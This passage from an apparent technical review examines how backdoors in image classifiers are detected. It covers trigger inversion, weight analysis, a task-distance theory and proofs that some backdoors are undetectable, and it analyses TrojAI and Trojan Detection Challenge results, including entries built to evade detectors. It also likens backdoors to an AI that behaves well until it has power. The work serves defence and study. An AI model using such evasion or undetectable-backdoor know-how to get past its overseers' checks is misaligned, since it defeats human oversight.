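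A detector's search can match the benchmark even more closely. ODSCAN, a method for networks that locate several objects in one picture, searches only for polygons and so rules out whole-image triggers by design. Its developers at Purdue University chose this restriction partly because some attackers train the network to ignore patches that merely resemble the trigger. The search then has to find nearly the right shape, which is easier if it considers only polygons. The developers also argue, as others have, that whole-image triggers are hard to create in physical scenes.

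FeatureRE and UNICORN, by contrast, aim to handle any type of trigger. FeatureRE looks at the network's internal features, the numbers that its middle layers compute from an image. The FeatureRE paper reports that the features of triggered images lie on a common flat surface, at right angles to those of ordinary images, and the method uses this pattern as a constraint in its search. UNICORN learns a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern. For example, faint stripes across a 32-by-32 picture alter all 1,024 pixels, but a single frequency describes them, so a tiny mask can capture them once the image has been converted into frequencies. Reese and colleagues report high success for both methods on several kinds of attack, including warps for FeatureRE.

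Even these methods need the trigger to be simple in some description of the image. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that inversion "assumes that the trigger is consistent and small (in the feature space)". A sepia tone changes every pixel but may shift the network's internal features in one consistent direction, and a method that searches the feature space could still find it. The limitation is therefore narrower than the usual complaint about patches, and it applies most clearly to triggers that adapt to each image. Reese and colleagues add that inversion also has difficulty with several triggers for the same label and with triggers that look like ordinary data.

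### Judging a model by its weights

In weight analysis, the defender examines only the network's parameters, without searching for the trigger or running any images through the network. The theory is that planting a backdoor changes the parameters in a detectable way, whatever the trigger looks like.

In a typical pipeline, the defender summarises each layer with simple statistics, such as its smallest, largest and average weight. Singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions, are also common. The defender computes these numbers for many models known to be clean or backdoored and trains an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups. Classifying a new model then takes one quick calculation.

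A more direct approach feeds the weights themselves to the classifier. One TrojAI method picks the 25 most informative blocks of weights, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them, and fits a logistic regression. The arbitrary order of neurons in a layer complicates this, because swapping two neurons along with their connections moves their weights to different places in the list without changing the network's behaviour. Sorting the weights by size solves this problem, since (0.3, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −0.1) become the same list, but discards each weight's position. Sorting helped a great deal with networks trained from random starting weights. It made results worse in a TrojAI round whose networks mostly began from shared pretrained weights, presumably because their neurons were already in matching order.

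The classifier learns from reference models, so if every backdoored model in that set has a patch trigger, it may learn the traces that patches leave and miss those of a filter. Reese and colleagues report an encouraging test of this on 400 small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Some had a checkerboard trigger and others a watermark. Even when the classifier was trained on one trigger and tested on the other, its ROC-AUC was as high as 0.99. Both triggers are fixed patterns, though, so the test doesn't cover triggers that vary from image to image.

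A few weight-based methods need no reference set in their simplest form. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* examines only the final layer, where each label has its own row of weights. If a backdoor sends images of every class to one label, that label must respond to a much wider range of features than the others, so its row accumulates positive weights. A standard outlier test, Dixon's Q, then divides the gap between the largest row sum and its nearest neighbour by the full range. If nine row sums range from 1.0 to 1.8 and the tenth is 4.2, Q is 2.4 / 3.2 = 0.75, well above the usual cut-off of about 0.47 for ten values. The method doesn't depend on the trigger's shape, but it assumes that the backdoor works on every class. A polygon that affects only one class of sign may not raise the row sum enough to be detected.

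Weight analysis generally works less well on large networks. A large network with a simple task has many spare parameters, and a backdoor can spread thinly across them. Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as models grew, with the data and trigger type held fixed. They caution that larger models also give the classifier more features to learn from, so it needs more reference models. Weight analysis also yields only a probability, whereas a successful inversion gives the defender a trigger to test.

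A patch benchmark limits trigger inversion and weight analysis differently. Inversion can find only triggers that the designer's formula can represent. Weight analysis depends on the reference models, so adding models with filter triggers to the training set may be enough to extend a detector trained only on patches.

### How far a backdoor departs from normal behaviour

Neither approach explains why some backdoors are harder to find than others. Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington proposed a general explanation, first in the paper by Tang and colleagues and then in a chapter of the TrojAI final report. They treat a network's task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and answers. The task distance is the total variation distance between the normal distribution and the one with the backdoor, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any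 set of pairs. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

Suppose half the examples in the normal task are stop signs labelled "stop" and the other half are speed-limit signs labelled "speed limit". With the backdoor, each of these groups makes up 45% of the examples, and the remaining 10% are stop signs with a sticker, labelled "speed limit". The task distance is 0.10, the extra probability on the stickered signs. Someone who saw one image and its label and had to guess which distribution they came from could be right at most 55% of the time.

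Four quantities control the distance:

- **Pr(B)** is the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoor would work if someone added the trigger.
- **β** compares how often triggered inputs occur in the backdoor distribution with how often the corresponding clean inputs occur normally. It rises with the share of poisoned training data.
- **κ** measures how much rarer those inputs become in ordinary data once they carry the trigger.
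- **Δ** measures how much the two distributions disagree about the answers to triggered inputs.

If κβ is at least 1, the distance d lies between two limits:

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·Pr(B)

Z is a correction that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. If a backdoor works on half of all inputs, β is 0.1, and the trigger makes images 1,000 times rarer, Z is about 1.05 and the distance is about 0.048 whatever the value of Δ. Halving β roughly halves the distance, to 0.024.

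The choice of trigger affects the formula only through how rare the trigger is in ordinary data, how many inputs it works on, β and Δ. Its size in pixels is not a factor, so a yellow square and a sepia tone have the same limits if they match on these quantities. A trigger that also works in slightly altered form tends to work on more inputs, which raises Pr(B). TrojAI's early polygons tolerated such changes, since a plain square could usually replace them. The conditional polygons of Rounds 4 and 11 worked in fewer situations, so by this measure they were closer to normal behaviour than a plain polygon, although they were still patches.

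Sample-specific triggers can escape detection by Neural Cleanse by changing from image to image, without being any closer to normal behaviour. A trigger that varies with the image has to carry more information, and Tang and colleagues found that one such attack changed the image more than twice as much as a BadNets patch did, with an L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes) of 5.96 against 2.37. Larger changes make the altered images less likely to occur in ordinary data, which tends to increase their distance from normal behaviour.

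To examine how well the distance predicts detection, Tang and colleagues derive three limits using a number α that increases with the distance. They assume a fixed trigger, well-trained models and the value of β that minimizes the distance.

| What the detector compares | Limit on the difference between backdoored and clean models |
|---|---|
| Outputs on triggered inputs | At most α·κ on average |
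| Weights | At least α times a factor that depends on the network and inputs |
| Internal activations | Test statistic at most α² times a factor that grows with the number of samples |

When α·κ is small, the two models must give similar outputs on triggered images, which makes comparing outputs hard. The result for weights is only a lower limit, so a small distance allows the weights to be close but doesn't force them to be. The limit on activations loosens as the defender collects more data. With 100 samples from each model, the sample-size part of the factor is 50, and with 10,000 it is 5,000. The idea that closer backdoors are harder to find therefore has firmer theoretical support for detectors that compare outputs, such as Neural Cleanse, than for those that compare weights.

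If this account is right, the number of trigger types in a benchmark doesn't show how hard it is. A benchmark made entirely of patches could still be demanding if the patches differ in how rare they are, how widely they work and how much poisoned data the attacker used, while one with many trigger types could be easy if every trigger is rare and works on everything.

### Limits that apply to every detector

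*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on detectors meant to work for any trigger. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, every such detector does no better than a coin toss on some combination of clean data and backdoor. This holds even for a detector given the full training set and exact knowledge of what clean data looks like, which is far more than a real one would have.

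When the number of possible inputs is finite, detection is possible only if the training set is large enough, and for images the required size is impractically large. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture with 256 levels of brightness has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 1,889 digits. If the detector may be wrong a quarter of the time and the total variation distance between clean and backdoored data is at least 0.99, the formula for the required size gives a number with more than 900 digits.

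This is a worst case over every conceivable task and attack, and real photographs are far more orderly. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific scenarios. They conclude that every successful detector relies on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designers state it. A detector that looks for something small and fixed assumes that the attacker's trigger is small and fixed, which is reasonable as long as the attackers a defender expects use such triggers.

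The limit on detection also disappears when clean and backdoored data never overlap. If no ordinary photograph contains a bomb sticker on a stop sign, one such picture in the training set reveals the attack. This doesn't make patches easy to detect for someone who has only the finished model, because the proof that detection is possible in this case relies on access to the training data. A patch benchmark can measure how well a detector performs against attackers who use patches, but no mix of triggers, however broad, could certify a detector against all attackers.

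Pichler and colleagues consider how much information a detector has. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider how much computation a detector would need. They prove two results, which differ in what the detector has access to.

- **Inputs and answers only.** Assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does. Then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by feeding inputs to the model and reading its answers.
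- **The whole model and its training data.** Assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Then for a training method called Random Fourier Features, there is a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect even with every weight and all the training data in hand.

"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A detector that had unlimited time or broke the cryptographic assumption might succeed.

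The first result applies to every kind of network, but only to detectors limited to the network's inputs and outputs. Neural Cleanse also uses the network's weights to compute gradients, so the result doesn't cover it. The second result applies to every efficient detector, but only for networks produced by Random Fourier Features, which have one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. They call this work a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that ordinary networks go through. TrojAI's image classifiers are deep networks with trained layers, so the second result doesn't apply to them.

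A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that sets off the backdoor, the change no longer affects the result. But the defender needs to know roughly how large that change can be, and more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change.

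The second theorem also shows that a small, fixed trigger can be hard to find. Its trigger changes only a small share of the input's values and is the same for every input, so anyone who has seen one triggered example can make more. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small and fixed, yet no efficient detector can find this backdoor if the assumption about lattices holds. Adding filters or warps to a patch benchmark would not test for such a backdoor, because a hard mathematical problem protects it, rather than the trigger's appearance.

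## What the TrojAI results show about patches and filters

Filters first appeared in Round 2 of TrojAI, where they made up half of the triggers. The Purdue University team scored the same in Round 2 as in Round 1. This counts against the claim that patches are much easier to detect than filters, since adding filters should then have lowered the score. But the teams had training models with filters and could rebuild their detectors, so the result is weak evidence about how a detector built only for patches would have done.

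The contest's design made scores hard to inflate. Teams could submit a new version of a detector roughly every 12 hours, but they never saw the test models. NIST also kept a second sealed set, the holdout, to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

### Scores before and after filters

The team IceTorch did best on the Round 1 holdout models, where every trigger was a polygon. NIST reported a ROC-AUC of 0.971 and a cross-entropy of 0.225 for the team's leading entry. The 95% margin on the cross-entropy was 0.098, so the upper end of the range, 0.323, was still below the pass mark of 0.3465. Perspecta also passed, but Cassandra-XF failed with a cross-entropy of 0.414. At least one team could therefore detect plain polygons reliably by August 2020.

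The table gives the scores that Reese and colleagues report for three teams that used trigger inversion: Purdue, the research institute SRI and Indiana University Bloomington. Each team's cells show the ROC-AUC followed by the cross-entropy. The last column shows the lowest cross-entropy that any submission achieved on the test set.

| Round | Share of patches | Purdue | SRI | Indiana | Lowest cross-entropy |
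|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – | 0.303 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 | 0.300 |
| 4 | About 28% | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 | 0.322 |
| 11 | Not stated | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – | – |

Purdue's ROC-AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 while the share of patches fell from 100% to about 28%. SRI's ROC-AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.93 between Rounds 2 and 4, as filters became more common. Neither team's results suggest a detector that finds patches but misses filters.

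Indiana's scores are close to what we would expect from a detector that works only on patch triggers. If a detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.91 on patch models, as Purdue's did in Round 1, and could only guess on filter models, its overall ROC-AUC would be 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.705 in Rounds 2 and 3, and 0.28 × 0.91 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.615 in Round 4. Indiana scored 0.71, 0.65 and 0.61. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the detector failed on filters, because Reese and colleagues don't split the scores by trigger and Round 4 was harder in other ways too. Indiana's cross-entropy of 6.19 shows a separate problem. It is about nine times as high as the score for always answering 0.5, and a detector can reach it only by giving near-certain answers that are wrong for many models.

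There are three reasons to be cautious about Purdue's steady scores. First, the test sets were small. A standard formula for the error of a ROC-AUC gives a 95% margin of about 0.08 for the difference between two scores of 0.91, one on 100 models and the other on 144, so a real drop of several points could have gone unnoticed.

The pass mark also seems to have affected how hard teams tried. Reese and colleagues observe that once a team had beaten a round, it tended to move on to experimental methods that did worse. The lowest cross-entropies in the first four rounds all lie between 0.300 and 0.324, just below the mark, as would be expected if teams worked until they passed and then stopped, whether the round was easy or hard.

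The third is that teams could treat filters as a separate problem. The University of California San Diego (UCSD) team, which worked with the chip designer Arm, did this explicitly, searching first for polygons and then for filters. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* reports a ROC-AUC of 0.93 for this approach on TrojAI models. SRI's TopoTrigger, by contrast, looks for localised patches, and its developers reported strong results on Round 1 and Round 4. It may have caught some filter backdoors by accident, since a polygon can trigger some of them.

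A steady score therefore shows that a team could adapt to a known change in the triggers. Testing whether a detector works on unfamiliar triggers requires running it unchanged on models it was not built for.

### Detectors run on other rounds

NIST ran such a test, using the detectors submitted to Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. Reese and colleagues show the results as colour charts of cross-entropy, on a scale from the pass mark to the score for always answering 0.5. The table condenses their written description of the patterns.

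| Team | Built for | On Round 2 | On Round 3 | On Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | Round 2 | Good | Slightly useful | Poor |
| SRI | Round 2 | Good | Slightly useful | Slightly useful |
| UCSD | Round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| SRI | Round 3 | A little better than UCSD | A little worse than UCSD | A little better than UCSD |
| Purdue | Round 3 | Good for several versions | Good | Poor |
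| SRI | Round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Purdue | Round 4 | Good for some versions | Fair | Good |

These are the stronger teams. Many of the others did poorly even on the round they had entered.

Rounds 2 and 3 make the most useful comparison because both split their triggers evenly between polygons and filters, and the only design difference was Round 3's adversarial training. Trigger type therefore can't explain why UCSD's Round 3 detector did well on Round 3 and poorly on Round 2. A more likely cause is the backdoor-like weaknesses in Round 2's clean models, which would have caused false alarms in a detector tuned to the cleaner models of Round 3.

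False alarms were generally a large part of the problem. Purdue's EX-RAY checks whether a trigger found by another detector merely reproduces the natural differences between two classes. According to Reese and colleagues, adding this check, without searching for a new kind of trigger, improved the overall accuracy of Artificial Brain Stimulation by 17–41%, of Neural Cleanse by 25%, and of an SRI detector by 2–15%.

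The move to Round 4 is harder to interpret. None of Purdue's Round 3 detectors carried over to it, and any of several changes could be the cause. Round 4 had more filters, but it also added conditional triggers and models with two triggers, and gave detectors fewer clean images.

Cross-entropy may also exaggerate some of the failures, since it penalises a detector that ranks the models correctly but needs recalibration. ROC-AUC figures for the same runs would identify these detectors, but Reese and colleagues describe only the cross-entropy results.

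Even with that reservation, the test gives some support to the claim that detectors fail outside the conditions they were tuned for. But it suggests that the trigger type is only one of those conditions, so a team that had tuned its detector on filters, or on an equal mix of patches and filters, could have had the same trouble.

Purdue's later detectors generalised better than its early ones. Some of its Round 4 detectors did well on Round 2 and reasonably on Round 3, whereas its earlier detectors had failed on later rounds. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme. The improvement shows that exposure to more varied models can help, although by then Purdue had seen training models from all three rounds.

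NIST also looked for overfitting within Round 4 by comparing each submission's scores on the training, test and holdout models. Purdue's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on both sealed sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the sealed ones, and beat the round. The teams had overfitted to the training models, which they could see. Repeated submissions had not let them learn the test set, since their scores on it were not much better than on the holdout set.

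### Round 11 and the missing filters

The most direct evidence on patches and filters comes from Round 11, and it goes against the complaint. Reese and colleagues studied which properties of a model made detectors more likely to misjudge it. They kept only detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5, a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and results for more than half of the models. The remaining 96 detectors came from six teams and had an average ROC-AUC of 0.924.

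For each detector, the analysts built a decision tree, a branching series of questions about a model's recorded properties, such as its number of classes or its learning rate. The tree predicts whether the detector judged the model correctly. The analysts then used Shapley values to measure how much each property contributed to each prediction.

For example, suppose a detector is right about 85% of models on average, but a tree predicts only 60% accuracy for models with few classes and no filter trigger. Accounting for the missing filter first lowers the prediction from 85% to 75%, and the low number of classes then lowers it to 60%. In the opposite order, the number of classes lowers it to 78% and the missing filter lowers it to 60%. The missing filter lowers the prediction by 10 points in one order and 18 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, −14. The number of classes has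 a Shapley value of −11, the rest of the 25-point drop.

Detection accuracy varied with the number of filter triggers, and was more than 20% lower on backdoored models with none. Reese and colleagues conclude that polygons and localised filters, which change only part of the image, were harder to detect than filters over the whole image. They suggest that transforming the entire image may evade detection less effectively.

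This is the opposite of what the claim about easy patches predicts. The effect is also hard to dismiss because it was larger than those of most other properties in the round. For example, accuracy was an average of 3% lower on models with high learning rates. Accuracy was 76% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on those with more.

But the comparison is between models with no filter and models with at least one, and these groups also differ in other ways. NIST put one, two or four triggers in each backdoored model. A model with four triggers is much more likely to include a filter than a model with one, so the group without filters probably had a larger share of single-trigger models.

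The test set had 216 models, half of them backdoored. Suppose 36 of the backdoored models had one trigger, 36 had two and 36 had four, and each trigger was equally likely to be a polygon or a filter.

| Triggers in the model | Models with no filter | Models with at least one filter |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 18 |
| Two | 9 | 27 |
| Four | About 2 | About 34 |
| **Total** | **About 29** | **About 79** |

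Single-trigger models would then make up 62% of the group without filters but only 23% of the group with them. If single-trigger models were harder to detect regardless of trigger type, the group without filters would look harder. But to produce the whole 20-point gap, having a single trigger would have to lower accuracy by about 50 points, which is implausible. If it lowered accuracy by 20 points, it would explain about 8 points of the gap.

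Reese and colleagues also report that the number of triggers shifted accuracy by no more than 2%. This is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems, because the number of filters in a model partly reflects its total number of triggers. Once a decision tree has split on the number of filters, splitting on the total number of triggers adds less information, so some of the importance assigned to filters may belong to the total.

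Conditional triggers could also explain part of the gap. Only polygons could have a spatial condition, and a polygon that works in only one corner of the sign gives a search fewer chances to find it than a filter that works on the whole image. If this explains the gap, polygons without a condition might be no harder to detect than filters. The analysts found no more than a 2% effect for any particular trigger configuration, but overlapping properties complicate that result too.

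The many decoys in Round 11 may also have made polygons harder to find. If a model has learned to ignore near-matches, a detector can no longer rely on a plain square as a substitute for the true polygon. This affects a search that tries every filter on a short list much less, because one of the filters it tries is an exact match. Decoys also appeared in clean models, so a team that made its detector less sensitive to polygons to avoid false alarms would have missed more real polygon triggers.

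The small number of models also makes the comparison uncertain. In the example above, the group without filters contains about 29 models, so a 20-point gap amounts to about six more missed models. Having 96 detectors doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they were all tested on the same models. The detectors also weren't independent. Perspecta alone supplied 32, and different versions of one team's detector are likely to make similar mistakes.

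The trees fit the data well, with an F1 score of 97%. F1 combines the share of a tree's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. But the analysts did not limit the trees' depth, gave them 66 properties to choose from, and measured the fit on the same data used to build them. A tree this flexible can fit 216 models very well without identifying what caused the detectors' errors.

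A cleaner test would compare polygons with whole-image filters using only models that have a single trigger and no spatial condition. NIST's metadata records these properties, so researchers could do this with the existing models, although the groups would be small. Until someone does, the Round 11 result is good evidence that filters were not the harder trigger for these detectors, but weaker evidence that polygons were harder because they were local.

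It also applies to more than patch searches. One of the six teams, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), mainly used weight analysis. Its detectors do not need a formula for the trigger, so the fit between the trigger and a search formula can't explain all of the results.

For one team, the choice of network made a larger difference than the missing filters did on average. The detectors that Indiana entered jointly with Perspecta correctly classified 95% of the models built on ResNet-50 but only 67% of those built on MobileNet v2, a smaller network. The gap was about 11 points for ICSI's detectors, and SRI's did equally well on both networks. Across all six teams, Reese and colleagues found that the choice of network had little effect.

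### Whether other image rounds agree

Reese and colleagues applied the same analysis to Round 4, where 14 detectors qualified, ten from Purdue and four from SRI. They do not report trigger type as an important property, although by then filters outnumbered polygons by more than two to one. Round 4 therefore neither replicates nor contradicts the Round 11 result.

The number of triggers affected detection in Round 4. The accuracy of Purdue's detectors shifted by about 8% on average for models with a single trigger. An analysis by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory found that the round's best detector gave higher probabilities to backdoored models with two triggers than to those with one. The number of triggers could therefore plausibly explain part of the gap in Round 11, but not all of it.

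Both teams' detectors were also sensitive to the trigger fraction, or how extensively the trigger appears in the training data. The final report contradicts itself about the direction of this effect. According to its discussion of the results, detection became harder as the fraction rose, but its conclusion for the same round lists lower fractions among the features that made detection hard.

The method can easily produce this kind of conflict. The analysts explain that their sensitivity measures show how much a property matters but not whether it raises or lowers accuracy, so they had to work out the direction separately. The theory of task distance fits the conclusion better, because more poisoned data moves the model further from normal behaviour. But the theory can't show which sentence reports the experiment correctly, so the Round 4 result on trigger fraction supports neither view.

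Other findings reversed between rounds. In Round 4, detectors did worse on backdoored models with lower task accuracy, but in Round 11 they did worse on those with higher accuracy. In Round 4, Purdue's detectors were more sensitive to low numbers of classes and SRI's to high numbers, while in Round 11 all the teams struggled with low numbers. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes in the detectors and better-balanced data may be responsible. Given these reversals, a result about filters from a single round needs to be replicated.

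The analysts tried to make the rounds easier to compare by running older detectors on the Round 11 models. The detectors could not load the new models after an upgrade to PyTorch, the software library behind them, so nobody knows whether the 2021 detectors would also have had more trouble detecting Round 11's polygons than its filters.

TrojAI also ran rounds on object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. A trigger in these models can change a label or delete, add or move a box. Purdue came first in both Round 10 (August 2022), with a ROC-AUC of 0.96, and Round 13 (February 2023), with 0.93, using versions of its ODSCAN method. Polygons were probably the usual trigger in these rounds, since ODSCAN won while searching only for polygons.

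Other methods had much more trouble with patches than these high-scoring ones. A search must consider every possible combination of object, box and target class, and Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model. The limit in Round 10 was ten minutes. On 594 models from the two rounds, ODSCAN had an average detection accuracy of 0.94, while six scanners designed to find patches in image classifiers and adapted to object detectors averaged 0.61.

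In Round 13, too, how much a trigger's properties affected accuracy depended on the detector. Only Purdue's detectors met the analysts' usual standard, and almost no property of the trigger affected their accuracy. The analysts then lowered the standard to include detectors from SRI and ICSI, which had average ROC-AUCs of 0.758 and 0.722. ICSI's detectors were sensitive to grey polygons and to polygons with few sides, and both teams' detectors were more sensitive to small polygons.

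In Round 10, 70 detectors from ten teams qualified, and a trigger's effect mattered more than its appearance. The detectors caught 67% of the backdoors that changed an object's label and about 93% of those with other effects. The second figure is calculated from the published accuracies for all backdoored models and for label changes. This 26-point gap is at least as large as the one between the two groups in Round 11, but it does not depend on replacing patches with another kind of trigger.

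The Round 10 results on trigger size conflict as well. In the results table, accuracy is 89% when the trigger's maximum coverage is below 6% of the object and 78% when the maximum is higher, so smaller triggers appear easier to detect. But the written conclusion is that bigger triggers made identification easier. The table is more direct evidence, but the counts imply that only 11 of the backdoored models had the smaller triggers, compared with 61 that had larger ones. Neither the table nor the written conclusion is a sound basis for saying how size affects detection.

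### The programme's own lessons

Reese and colleagues list overfitting as a constant challenge. Detectors adapted to their training models or to the characteristics of one round, so they handled other data and other kinds of trigger less well. Reese and colleagues found the detectors fairly robust to changes in network architecture and source data, but very sensitive to training settings, model accuracy, noise and the properties of the trigger. They infer that teams put much of their effort into tuning for each round.

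In response, the organisers released fewer training models in later rounds and sometimes gave teams only one clean and one backdoored example, to push them towards methods that needed less tuning. This addressed a wider problem than the choice of triggers, because adding warps or blended patterns to a large training set would have given the teams more triggers to tune for without testing how their detectors handled an unfamiliar one.

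Combining detectors from different teams also helped. The Applied Physics Laboratory trained a model to merge each team's best submission and tested it on held-out models. This lowered the best cross-entropy from 0.300 to 0.204 in Round 3 and from 0.322 to 0.228 in Round 4, but did not help in Round 2. The detectors were therefore making different mistakes, and a backdoor that one missed was not necessarily hard for the others.

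These lessons support the claim that detectors fail outside the settings they were tuned for, but they don't show that patches are the cause. The strongest evidence that trigger type matters by itself would come from training one detector only on polygons and another only on filters, then testing each on both. TrojAI had the models for this experiment, but its cross-round test used the detectors that teams had submitted, which were usually trained on both triggers.

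The final report also acknowledges that many early rounds "were focused on simple attacks" and that the programme's work on more advanced ones was limited. This partly overlaps with the complaint about patches, but the report's examples of advanced attacks are adaptive triggers and backdoors protected by cryptography, so filters from a short, known list count as simple along with polygons.

TrojAI's image rounds used only polygon patches and filters as triggers. Their results give little support to the claim that patches are easier to detect than filters, and they cannot test whether patches are easier to detect than warps, faint blends or triggers generated separately for each image.

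## Two other competitions: altered patches and triggers people can recognise

The TrojAI evaluators made backdoors harder to find mostly by changing the triggers. In 2022 the organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, took two familiar triggers and changed how the networks learned them. Another competition, which ended in March 2024, used a single network whose triggers were patches, whole-image styles and everyday objects. Its organisers wanted to know whether people could work out what they were.

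### Familiar triggers, altered training

For the 2022 challenge, Mazeika and colleagues trained 8,000 networks on images from four standard collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and 100 classes (CIFAR-100), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The prize pool was $50,000, and 70 teams entered.

In the detection track, half of the backdoored networks had a patch trigger and half had a blended one. Each patch was a rectangle of random black and white pixels whose size and position varied between networks. Each blended trigger was a random pattern over the whole image. The organisers say in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* that they started from these two attacks because both are well known, then modified them to be harder to detect.

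One track used only patches, so patches were more common in the challenge as a whole. The split for each track on the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, combined with the figures for the final round, implies that 6,000 of the 8,000 networks had a backdoor and 4,000 of those, or two thirds, had a patch trigger.

The organisers modified the training. They started each backdoored network from a clean one, kept it similar to clean networks while it learned the trigger, and trained it to ignore other patterns. A detector had to get much closer to the real pattern than in TrojAI's early rounds, where a plain square could usually replace the true polygon. Even a 5-by-5 patch of black and white pixels has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible versions.

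In other ways the task was easier than TrojAI's. Every backdoor was all-to-one: the trigger caused images of every class to be given the same label, so a search had to consider each label only once. Teams could also use all the clean images in the four collections, while TrojAI provided only a few per class.

### Near-perfect detection, poor reconstruction

The main round had four tasks. Teams could detect backdoored networks, predict which label a backdoor led to, mark the pixels that a patch covered, or plant backdoors that evaded a set of detectors. In the final round, teams had to detect networks that the organisers had backdoored using one of the entries to the fourth task.

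The organisers compared the entries with Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection). MNTD feeds each network a set of learned inputs and trains a classifier on the outputs.

| Task | Measure | Baselines | Top three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | ROC-AUC | Neural Cleanse 0.737, MNTD 0.634, ABS 0.629 | Exness 0.9998, QCRI 0.9996, HRI 0.995 |
| Target label | Accuracy | Neural Cleanse 55.7%, ABS 41.6%, MNTD 28.6% | HRI 98.6%, PurdueRutgers 96.2%, Exness 95.5% |
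| Patch location | Overlap with the true patch | Neural Cleanse 6.6%, MNTD 5.5% | HRI 28.4%, PurdueRutgers 28.1%, Exness 11.1% |
| Evasion (lower is better) | Highest ROC-AUC among three detectors | Ordinary backdoors 0.941, organisers' altered ones 0.739 | Di Tang 0.493, NJUST 0.526, HRI 0.542 |
| Final round | ROC-AUC | Neural Cleanse 0.603, MNTD 0.498, ABS 0.490 | Di Tang 1.000, IUB 1.000, Exness 0.997 |

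The detection test set had 500 backdoored and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network. Exness ranked about 50 of these pairs incorrectly, and Neural Cleanse about 66,000.

The baselines may be somewhat too low. In *Primary Round Concluded* (2022), a thread on the challenge's forum, Mazeika explained that the organisers had written their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the challenge's networks. They hadn't yet asked the original developers to check either one.

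These scores show very little about whether patches were easier to detect than blended triggers. Mazeika and colleagues report one ROC-AUC for both types, and when a test has equal numbers of each, that figure is the average of the two separate ones. Exness scored so high that any difference must be tiny. Even if all its errors were on one type of trigger, its ROC-AUC on that type would be 0.9996. Neural Cleanse's 0.737 could mean 0.974 on patches and chance performance (0.5) on blended triggers, as its search formula would lead us to expect, but it could also mean 0.737 on both.

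Locating a patch was much harder than detecting that a network had a backdoor. The organisers scored each answer by dividing its overlap with the true patch by the total area the two covered. The winning entry averaged 28.4%, which is the score for two squares of equal size when each covers about 44% of the other. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a network can accidentally learn extra triggers, so an answer in the wrong place may still work. But they had trained these networks to ignore other patterns, which makes accidental triggers a weaker explanation for the low scores. No team could reliably outline the triggers in this track, even though all of them were visible rectangles in fixed places, the kind that critics usually treat as easy.

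### The same trigger in harder networks

In the evasion track, all teams had to plant the same triggers. The organisers specified the trigger and target label for each of 200 digit classifiers and applied the 97% minimum for ASR.

For networks with ordinary backdoors, the best of the three detectors had a ROC-AUC of 0.941. The organisers' altered training lowered this to 0.739, and the three winning entries lowered it to between 0.49 and 0.54. The specified triggers were the same, so their appearance can't explain the drop.

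The winning scores exaggerate the drop a little. Two of the three detectors followed fixed rules, and the scoring rewarded teams for pushing them below 0.5. A detector that scores 0.3 is wrong so consistently that reversing its answers gives 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues say the winners still beat the organisers' own backdoors after allowing for this. The third detector, MNTD, retrained on every submission and fell to chance.

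According to the challenge's home page, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), the final round would use the first-placed evasive entry. The organisers instead used the method of the second-placed team, NJUST, to train 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them backdoored. The three baseline detectors did poorly, two of them no better than chance. Yet two teams ranked every backdoored network above every clean one, for both patch and blended triggers. A backdoor that defeats the known detectors may therefore be easy for a new detector to find.

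One rule may have helped by letting teams compare the test networks with each other, for instance by sorting them into clusters. All the backdoored networks in the final round were made with the same method. Someone checking a single downloaded model has no such group to compare it with.

The organisers ran the challenge partly because they saw backdoors as the closest existing parallel to an AI system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop behaving well. The final round offers modest evidence about that worry, since it involved small digit classifiers whose backdoors all did the same simple thing.

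### Why weight analysis did so well

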